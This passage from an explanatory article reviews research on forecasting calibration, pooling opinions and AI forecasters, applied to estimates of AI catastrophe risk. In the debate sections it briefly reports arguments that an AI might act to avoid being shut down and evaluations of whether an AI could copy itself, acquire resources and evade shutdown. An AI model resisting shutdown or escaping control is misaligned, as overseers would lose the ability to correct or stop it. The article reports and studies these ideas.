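| Art history lesson (30) | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| Neither (25) | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

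Feedback on performance reduced overconfidence without improving resolution. The art history lesson improved resolution, but it did not reduce overconfidence on the hard slides and increased it on the easy ones. The control group also improved somewhat on the easy slides, so the benefits of both kinds of training are clear only for the hard ones.

The students who received performance feedback became less overconfident because they gave less extreme answers. The experimenter had advised them to be careful with 0% and 100%, and in the second test most of their answers fell between 30% and 70%. The other two groups answered 0% or 100% more often than anything else, and those answers were generally the worst calibrated. Giving less extreme answers improved the performance group's calibration on the hard slides, but left them slightly underconfident on the easy slides, where they had been only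 a little overconfident.

The art history lesson raised students' accuracy on the hard slides from 57% to 71%, but on the easy slides their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Stone and Opel suspect that students expected to get nearly everything right because the handout listed the features of each period so firmly. They compare this with a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, in which psychologists became more confident in their judgements of a patient as they read more about him, but hardly more accurate. Similarly, a person who spends a year reading about AI might get much better at telling likely developments from unlikely ones and still become too sure of their conclusions.

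Even so, the students who took the lesson improved their Brier score on the hard slides from 0.287 to 0.233, while the performance group went from 0.293 to 0.259. The difference between those improvements could be chance, but there is no sign that better calibration improved scores more than knowing the subject did.

People can also learn from being told the right answers, without a summary of their performance. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, ran two experiments with people who tended to overestimate future inflation. Telling them the actual rate reduced both the upward bias and the overconfidence, and the improvement lasted after the feedback stopped. More feedback did not increase the effect. But the forecasts also became more scattered, and in one experiment this cancelled out the gain in accuracy, leaving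 forecasts less biased but no closer to the truth on average.

Results of this kind of feedback vary with the questions. In one experiment that Stone and Opel review, people answered five hard questions that looked easy, and those who learned how badly they had done became slightly underconfident on later questions. In another, people who learned the right answers to a vocabulary test became more overconfident. Stone and Opel argue that learning the right answers reduces overconfidence only when it gives people an accurate picture of how well they are doing.

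### The Good Judgment Project's trial

The best evidence that training improves forecasts of real events comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters. It competed in four yearly tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compares the forecasters the project trained with those it left untrained.

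Each year the agency set 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Participants chose which to answer and could revise their forecasts daily until the question closed. The project randomly assigned them to training or no training, and most who returned the next year stayed in the same group. Everyone could see their scores, and those who answered enough questions earned gift certificates worth up to $250.

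The training never took more than an hour. In the first year there were two versions. One taught probability, including base rates, averaging several estimates, and the difference between calibration and resolution. The other taught people to think through scenarios by questioning their assumptions and imagining the best and worst cases. The project merged the two in the second year, and in the third it expanded the lessons into a list with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW:

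| Letter | Lesson |
|---|---|
| C | Find comparison classes and their base rates |
| H | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Adjust forecasts when the news justifies it |
| M | Use mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Carry out post-mortems on past forecasts |
| S | Select the questions that deserve the most effort |
| K | Know the powerful people involved and what they want |
| N | Learn the norms and procedures of institutions |
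| O | Consider other perspectives |
| W | Allow for wildcards, such as accidents and rare shocks |

Chang and colleagues illustrate the first lesson with the 2002 claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of all countries, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, had such weapons. The intelligence services had specific reasons to suspect Iraq, so 17% was only a starting point. But there is no record that the analysts considered the base rate, and policymakers treated their conclusion as certain.

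The trained forecasters did better in all four years. The scores below use the older version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, so a person who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Year | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 0.42 (152 people) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 0.42 (same 152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
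| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The improvements were between 0.01 and 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1. A forecaster whose probabilities were all 10 to 16 percentage points too high would gain about as much by correcting them. That is a good result for an hour's work, though large differences between forecasters remained. Training, scores on tests of reasoning and numeracy, and how often people revised their forecasts together explained only 10 to 20% of the variation in accuracy.

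Because the project assigned people at random, training probably caused the improvement, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The analysis covers only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, so the groups would no longer be comparable if training made weaker forecasters more or less likely to drop out. The four years are also not separate experiments, because many people took part more than once. In the second year, about three-quarters of each group had taken part before. In the last three years, trained newcomers scored 10%, 3% and 7% better than untrained newcomers. Chance could explain any one of these differences, but all three favor training, and repeat participation could not have affected the first year, when everyone was new.

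Some of the benefit of training may have come from extra effort. In the third year, trained forecasters made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, including revisions, compared with 1.9 for untrained forecasters. Chang and colleagues found that part of the trained forecasters' advantage in the first and third years came from revising more often. Frequent revision helps with a question about an election in three months, because new polls keep arriving, but it would help less with a question about 2100, since decisive news may not arrive for decades.

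The project did not test the ten lessons separately, so nobody knows which of them worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which lessons they had used in explaining a forecast, and Chang and colleagues compared the results. Forecasts that cited comparison classes were more accurate, with an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for those that cited no lesson. This correlation does not prove that using base rates improved accuracy. Forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, and they may have done so mainly on questions with plenty of precedents, which tend to be easier, though the published averages may already allow for some differences in difficulty. More careful people may also have cited base rates more often.

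The post-mortem figures show how misleading such a comparison can be. Forecasts that cited post-mortems scored 1.04, far worse than a coin flip. Chang and colleagues argue that people usually carry out a post-mortem after a forecast has gone wrong, so a bad score probably led to the post-mortem and not the reverse. The scenario training in the first year also worked as well as the probability training, which is another reason not to give base rates all the credit.

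Even shorter training had a similar benefit in a later project, which built a system that combined human and machine forecasts (*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024)). Researchers gave a random group of participants about 30 minutes of training and gave the others popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips on accuracy. The trained group did better afterwards by 0.56 standard deviations, so the average trained person outperformed roughly 70% of the untrained group. Animated lessons worked better than static ones.

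### Overconfidence in the same tournaments

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) looked at overconfidence on its own, using nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 people in the first three tournaments. The project had also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15. For each forecast, Moore and colleagues took the outcome the person thought most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such outcomes happened.

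| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Moore and colleagues found overconfidence of about 3% overall and about 1% among trained people in teams. Training reduced overconfidence mainly by lowering confidence, while working in teams reduced it mainly by raising accuracy. Training cut overconfidence by about half among people working alone. The drop was almost as large among people in teams, but it was not statistically significant.

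The effect of an hour's training lasted for the whole forecasting year, which surprised Moore and colleagues because earlier studies had found that such gains faded. Regular scores may have helped participants remember the training, but the researchers could not test this because everyone received scores. People with two or three years' experience were no better calibrated than first-year participants, so practice and feedback alone don't seem to have improved calibration much.

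Training also doesn't explain most of the good calibration. Untrained people who worked alone were overconfident by only about 4 points, compared with an average of 9 in earlier research. They were unusually well educated, had volunteered for a forecasting competition, and knew that they would be scored. Their results may not apply to someone who has a strong opinion about AI and whose forecasts nobody scores.

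The remaining overconfidence was worst at the extremes. About 8% of all forecasts expressed complete certainty, and only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true about 90% of the time. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not noticeably better calibrated on it.

### A course that lowered confidence across the board

If training teaches people to judge their own knowledge, it should make overconfident people less sure and underconfident people more sure. Kelly and Mandel could check this, partly by luck. They gave the Hubbard course to 70 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested them about a week before the course and a couple of days after it. Each test had 20 true/false statements comparing the populations of two cities and 20 questions asking for a 90% range for one city's population.

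The analysts gave ranges that were much too narrow, as in most studies, but were underconfident about their true/false answers. After the course, their ranges were much better calibrated, but the analysts became even more underconfident on the true/false statements.

After the course, the analysts were still overconfident on one task and underconfident on the other. These errors nearly cancel out in an average over both tasks, so the fall in that average from 21 percentage points of overconfidence to 1 overstates the improvement. If the analysts had acquired a general skill, one would expect those who improved more on one task to improve more on the other, but they did not tend to. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly made people less confident, whether or not they needed to be.

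The course itself may explain this, because trainees repeatedly hear that they are probably overconfident, and in a premortem they look only for reasons to doubt an answer. A course that gave equal attention to underconfidence might do better. Analysts may also differ from other trainees, since earlier research found that Canadian intelligence forecasts were underconfident.

The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking a similar test twice. Harder questions in the second test are a less likely explanation. The analysts got slightly fewer true/false answers right in that test, 76% instead of 80%, but harder questions usually make people more overconfident, and the analysts' confidence must have fallen by more than their accuracy.

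A general drop in confidence could also explain Stone and Opel's results, since the students who received performance feedback avoided extreme answers on both hard and easy slides. The Good Judgment training lowered confidence too, but it probably did more than that, because its trainees also made more accurate forecasts and its lessons warned against both overconfidence and too much caution.

Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two experiments with 610 and 871 people, far more than in most studies of calibration feedback. Participants chose which of two cities had more people and stated their confidence. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third also received a score for each answer and a summary of their over- or underconfidence. Neither kind of feedback improved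 calibration. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were better calibrated, but they did not improve more than others.

The feedback in those experiments was automatic, whereas Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, and later Stone and Opel, discussed the results with each person. This may explain the difference. If so, taking a calibration quiz alone and glancing at the score probably won't help much.

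### From one subject to another

Nobody can practise on a long series of AI catastrophes, so people training to judge AI risk have to practise on something else. The evidence on whether the benefits of such training carry over is mixed. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that improvements carried over to similar tasks but not to dissimilar ones. In a 1999 study, training on general-knowledge questions reduced people's overconfidence in their memory of a crime they had witnessed, but did not improve their calibration by a broader measure.

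In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested this on 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students in Australia. All of them answered general-knowledge questions with ranges that they were supposed to be 80% sure contained the right answer. The researchers then emailed about half of them a document that showed how overconfident they had been and advised them to give wider ranges. The trained students' ranges contained the right answer 42% of the time before the training and 59% of the time on a second general-knowledge quiz afterwards, still well short of 80%.

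On petroleum questions, the trained students' ranges contained the answer about 50% of the time. Compared with their own first quiz, about half of their improvement had carried over. But the untrained students did equally well, which suggests that none of it had. This comparison is weak because the researchers matched the groups on their first results instead of assigning students at random, and moved two students who failed a quiz on the document into the untrained group. Also, 72% of the untrained students had learned about calibration before, compared with 40% of the trained students, which could have hidden a benefit. The researchers suspect that the trained students didn't recognise that a lesson from a trivia quiz applied to their own field.

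Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. They had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training in the more challenging version of the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and want further tests.

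The Good Judgment trial is stronger evidence that training can carry over, because an hour of general lessons improved forecasts on hundreds of different political and economic questions. But the project designed those lessons to win that tournament, and its forecasters kept receiving scores on the same kind of question they were answering.

### Forecasts about AI and distant catastrophes

A search found no trials that trained people in calibration and then scored their forecasts about AI. Sarma and colleagues describe the closest experiment, in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The researchers received no calibration training but may have learned from their first-year errors, which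 is hard to confirm without a control group. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. An organiser could turn one into a proper trial by training a random half of the participants.

Even that trial was very different from forecasting a catastrophe by 2100. The Good Judgment questions were open for an average of 114 days, and the agency tried to leave out events with a chance below 10% or above 90%. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research by Tetlock in which experts forecasting long-term outcomes in their own fields were overconfident by more than 20 percentage points. People forecasting short-term outcomes outside their expertise were overconfident by only about 3. So overconfidence is probably greater in long-term forecasts, but none of these trials lasted long enough to test whether training corrects it.

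Forecasts of small probabilities are also hard to check. The average forecaster in Moore and colleagues' data answered 65 questions. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 65 independent events whose real chance was 3%, there would still be a 14% chance that none of them happened, in which case the forecasts would look sensible. Checking whether a person's 1% forecasts should have been 3% takes several hundred questions.

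Training that lowers confidence could make estimates of AI risk worse. Less confident estimates are usually closer to 50%, so a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% would raise it, and a person at 95% would lower it. Suppose the right figure is 2% and training leads someone to say 10%. On average this worsens their Brier score by (0.10 − 0.02)², or 0.0064, which is less than the smallest improvement that the Good Judgment training produced. The same training could therefore improve a person's tournament scores while making their estimate of a rare catastrophe five times the right figure.

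Forecasts made with complete certainty have a poor record, which should still warn anyone who puts the risk at zero or 100%. How far they should move depends on the evidence about AI. The forecasting record doesn't justify a move to 16% or 84%, because the agency had chosen questions whose answers were in real doubt.

Practicing on AI questions that resolve within months at least avoids having to assume that calibration learned on trivia carries over to AI. It also lets people see whether their errors lean in one direction. If their forecasts of AI test scores are repeatedly too low, they have a reason to expect faster progress than they intuitively would. They would learn much less about whether advanced systems will cause a catastrophe.

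## Experiments on using other people's opinions

Asking other people what they think takes minutes, while practising on forecasts of AI test scores takes months. It can also cancel errors that a forecaster would never find alone. The benefit depends mainly on whether the other people's mistakes differ from the forecaster's.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and two people guess 90 and 120. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, or 250 on average. The average of their guesses is 105, which has a squared error of only 25. The improvement of 225 equals the variance of the guesses, since each lies 15 away from their average and 15² is 225. This is true of any set of guesses:

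squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

Each person's error is the distance from their guess to the group's average plus the distance from that average to the truth. Squaring this sum gives both squares plus a cross term. The cross terms add up to zero over the whole group because guesses above the average balance guesses below it, so the squared error of the average guess can't exceed the group's mean squared error. The Brier score is also a squared error, so an average of several probabilities never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them.

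Now suppose the two people guess 120 and 150. They miss by 20 and 50, or 35 on average, and the average of their guesses, 135, also misses by 35. Averaging doesn't reduce the typical miss because both guesses are too high. The squared error still falls by 225, from 1,450 to 1,225, but only because squaring gives more weight to the miss of 50. If both had guessed 120, the variance of their guesses would be zero and averaging would reduce neither error.

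Averaging more people's guesses doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose a shared bias makes everyone's guess too high by 10, and each person also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 20. One person's expected squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. For the average of 100 people it is 10² + 20²/100 = 104, and adding more people can't bring it below 100.

An adviser can be much less accurate than the person asking and still be worth listening to. If their errors are independent and unbiased, averaging the two estimates is more accurate on average than using the asker's alone, as long as the adviser's average squared error is less than three times the asker's.

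### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have argued about whether people should split the difference with someone equally able and well informed. In an example by David Christensen, two friends equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill evenly and work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has a special reason to trust their own answer, so both should become much less confident in it.

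Adam Elga defended a general version of this, the equal weight view. Before doing the sums, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to be right. Learning which answer is their own gives neither friend a reason to revise that judgement.

Thomas Kelly objected that this leaves out the evidence both people started from. If one of them reasoned well and the other made a mistake, the first has better grounds for keeping their view, even if both feel equally sure. This is a reasonable account of who is justified, but it doesn't much help someone worried about their own bias, because the person who made the mistake also believes they reasoned well.

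The equal weight view also applies to fewer disagreements than it seems to. Elga pointed out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so each has some reason to doubt that the other is equally reliable on the subject. People who disagree about AI risk are often in this position. But if people may use the disputed beliefs to judge an opponent less reliable, they can dismiss every critic that way. Christensen argued that the reasons for doubting someone's reliability should be independent of the dispute.

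### How people use advice

In laboratory experiments, people move towards other people's opinions, but usually by less than half the distance. In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published studies in which people estimated the dates of historical events, saw someone else's estimate, and then gave a final answer. The weight of the advice is the share of the distance that a person moves. Someone who first says 1850, hears 1890 and settles on 1862 has moved 12 years out of 40, a weight of 30%. The average weight was roughly the same, although a stranger's guess was about as likely to be right as the person's own. Participants also judged their advisers quickly, and good reputations were easier to lose than to gain.

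Giving another person's estimate a weight of 30% provides most of the benefit of splitting the difference. If both people's errors are independent and equally large, a 30% weight reduces expected squared error to 58% of what it would be if the advice were ignored, and splitting the difference reduces it to 50%. But in 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed that people often kept their own answer unchanged and at other times went halfway. Someone who ignores advice 40% of the time and splits the difference otherwise also has an average weight of 30%, but their expected squared error falls only to 70%.

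A 2022 meta-analysis by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues pooled more than a hundred data sets and found that people gave advice an average weight of about 39%, higher than the early figure but still below half.

Yaniv's explanation was that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. In later experiments he found that more knowledgeable people gave advice less weight, which makes sense if they know more than the adviser. He also found that people gave less weight to advice that was far from their first opinion. It is harder to judge whether this makes sense, since a large gap may mean that either the adviser or the person being advised is badly wrong.

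Most participants in these experiments see another person's estimate without the reasons for it, and they have no stake in the answer. If people moved too little toward others' opinions only because they lacked the reasons, those who spent months reading each other's arguments should move much closer together.

### Four months of debate in XPT

XPT tested this on forecasts of human extinction. Participants worked in teams, commented on one another's reasoning, and could win prizes for good explanations. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward the forecaster, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say.

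The median forecasts below come from Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
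| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. The AI experts still thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. For 2030 the ratio was about 200, so in relative terms they disagreed most about the near future.

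Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts, which still left a sixfold difference between the groups.

Much of the debate was about what a highly capable AI would do. Some participants argued that the risk was low, partly because killing millions of people in remote places would be difficult and an AI would have no reason to devote the resources to it. Others argued that an AI might use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, might act first to avoid being shut down, and would need to succeed only once.

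People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters earned higher scores overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew from years of discussion. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts. Their higher scores therefore don't show that superforecasters are right about the risk.

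The format may have discouraged people from changing their minds. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one participant doubted that comment threads suited such a complex subject and had wanted to set up calls. Another said they had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details of the question by then. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

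### A search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more conversation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried group were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

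Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median member of the worried group spent 31. Both groups read, wrote, talked on video calls and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. Most of the answers were due by 2030. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

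| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work | 90% | 88% |
| Year by which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

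The gap narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the worried group lowered their estimates. The debate was only partly responsible for this change. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

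The effect is small because people's estimates already reflect what they expect to learn. The sceptics gave the METR finding about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%. To be consistent, they would have to lower their 0.1% estimate only to about 0.09% if the finding never came. They were almost certain it would not come, so they expected to learn very little.

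The institute also gives an example of a question that would be more informative to a worried participant, one who puts the risk at 25%. The participant sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development, which would lower the estimate to 6.2%. Without it, the estimate rises to 29.7%. These average out to the original figure:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A person can expect their opinion to change a lot, but they can't expect it to change in a particular direction without being inconsistent. If they expect to be more sceptical in 2030, they should be more sceptical now.

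The two groups also needed different information. The worried group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted to know whether AI would help create lethal technologies or try to gain power in ways people could observe. Near-term economic growth and many common measures of AI progress would have changed few minds on either side.

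Some of the agreement in the last row of the table may come from the broader question rather than from a reconciliation of views. That row counts extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being, and it allows 1,000 years instead of about 75. The 20% and 0.12% also don't represent the range of informed opinion, since the institute recruited these people because they disagreed so strongly.

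### Stubbornness or different starting points

Karger and colleagues think that participants in XPT behaved more like people trying to confirm what they already believed than like impartial judges of evidence. This is easier when forecasting the distant future, because forecasters won't have to face an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, as this explanation predicts. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

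In the adversarial collaboration, both groups said that one of the most informative things they could learn was whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, which it considers a more likely explanation than conformity.

But people can also reason well from shared evidence and remain far apart. Suppose both groups learn of an event that is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply the odds it gives to catastrophe by five. The worried group would go from 20% to 56%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.6%. The gap in percentage points would grow, while the ratio between their odds would stay at about 200 to one.

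The two groups disagreed largely about which base rate to use. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a rapid extinction would be very surprising. The worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. The groups also disagreed about how far to trust arguments with many steps, which the worried group found more convincing. After the project, each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement.

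Different starting points probably explain more of the disagreement in the smaller project, where people talked at length and identified the beliefs that divided them. The evidence for motivated reasoning is stronger in XPT. We can't tell from either study how much starting points and motivated reasoning each contributed, because nobody knows how much a fair-minded participant would have changed their view. Starting points can also result from bias, since people can favour whichever reference class suits them.

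The equal weight view implies that both groups should have moved much further, unless they had independent reasons to think the other side was less reliable. Their track records don't give either group much reason to think so. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-run XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

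An outsider who wants to weight both groups equally must choose between averages, as with reference classes. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. For the XPT medians of 3% and 0.38%, the two methods give 1.7% and 1.1%, so the choice matters much less when opinions are closer together.

The groups could agree on some decisions without agreeing on how large the risk was. XPT participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. One sceptic in the smaller project called even a 1% risk high, and another thought the policies should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity was 1% or 25%.

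### Guessing what other people think

People often rely on their impression of what experts believe instead of looking up a survey. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) tested such impressions among 67 researchers and forecasters. The questions were about digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience), not AI risk. Participants estimated the chance that such minds would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer among people with the same kind of expertise.

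| Group | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy (18 people) | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research (18) | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and related fields (20) | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting (7) | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI specialists guessed 18 points too low, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The forecasters guessed about 15 points too high, but there were only seven of them. Philosophers and other academics were nearly right.

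Caviola and Saad offer several explanations for the low guesses. People may keep quiet about views that sound extreme, which makes those views seem rarer than they are. Each participant may have thought their insight into the subject was unusual. The survey may also have attracted people who expect digital minds soon, in which case the participants could have been right about their profession as a whole and wrong only about the people who took the survey.

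The most worried participants in XPT made the opposite mistake and overestimated other people's forecasts. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct both errors. It is safer to look up what people said and check how the researchers chose those people.

### AI systems as a second opinion

A forecaster can now also ask an AI system. The main trial of this is *AI-Augmented Predictions*, which Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues published in 2024. They gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Two groups had assistants based on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. One assistant was instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

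People with either GPT-4 assistant made forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group's. Oddly, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one, partly because of one question with extreme results. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. Six questions are too few to say exactly how much the quality of the advice mattered, but people clearly benefited from having a capable system to consult.

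AI forecasters have improved greatly since then. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare a team of ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. They scored −1.25 on 99 shared questions in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer.

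AI systems have done better in other contests. One won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants, on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

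The firm Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the answer, disputed that last result. In *Not So Fast*, it pointed out that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, when they worked mostly alone and made few updates. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare those predictions with AI predictions, and agrees that this becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus results don't have this weakness, because the humans and bots answered the same questions in the same months. These results make it hard to doubt that the best AI forecasters are now close to the best humans on questions that resolve within months.

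An AI's opinion may not be independent of other people's. On many ForecastBench questions, the systems can see the current price on a prediction market, which reflects the combined opinion of people betting on the outcome. Forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, as of August 2026, no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the prices it was given. Someone who averages a market price with the forecast of an AI that has copied it is counting one opinion twice. When asked about extinction, an AI may likewise repeat published estimates, such as Ord's one in ten, that the person asking has already seen.

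Combining forecasts from more bots can make the result worse. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots in the summer tournament, the score fell from −0.26 to −12.08. Most of the extra bots were weaker forecasters, and the variety they added didn't make up for that.

AI systems are most useful for gathering outside data that people don't have time to find. A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company estimates in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. A person judging AI risk could use such a system to collect dozens of reference classes, including some that count against their own view.

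There is much less reason to trust an AI's own probability of catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Both sides in the adversarial collaboration relied on such questions. Nobody has yet shown that AI systems forecast well over decades, and both human and AI forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress.

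An AI's answer also depends on its instructions. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most tournament questions, but it is also the assumption that separated the sceptics from the worried group. Telling the AI to assume the opposite may not help much. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI told to assume fast progress raises its estimates on every question about AI without really working out what fast progress implies.

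## Survey experiments on how questions are worded

People's answers depend on how researchers word a question. This matters to anyone who corrects a personal estimate by moving it towards the median of an expert survey. To measure the effect, researchers can randomly give people different versions of a question. If the versions describe the same event, any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the wording.

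### Every task and every job

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its largest published survey, of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The answers date from October 2023, so they are now more useful as evidence about wording than as forecasts.

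Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

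The table also covers two earlier surveys, from 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey. The dates come from the 2025 journal version of the newer paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Survey | Participants | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
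| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. If the two questions describe the same event, at least one of the dates is wrong by decades. Someone who expects such machines in 2035 and moves halfway towards the survey's date would end up at 2041 using the first question and about 2075 using the second.

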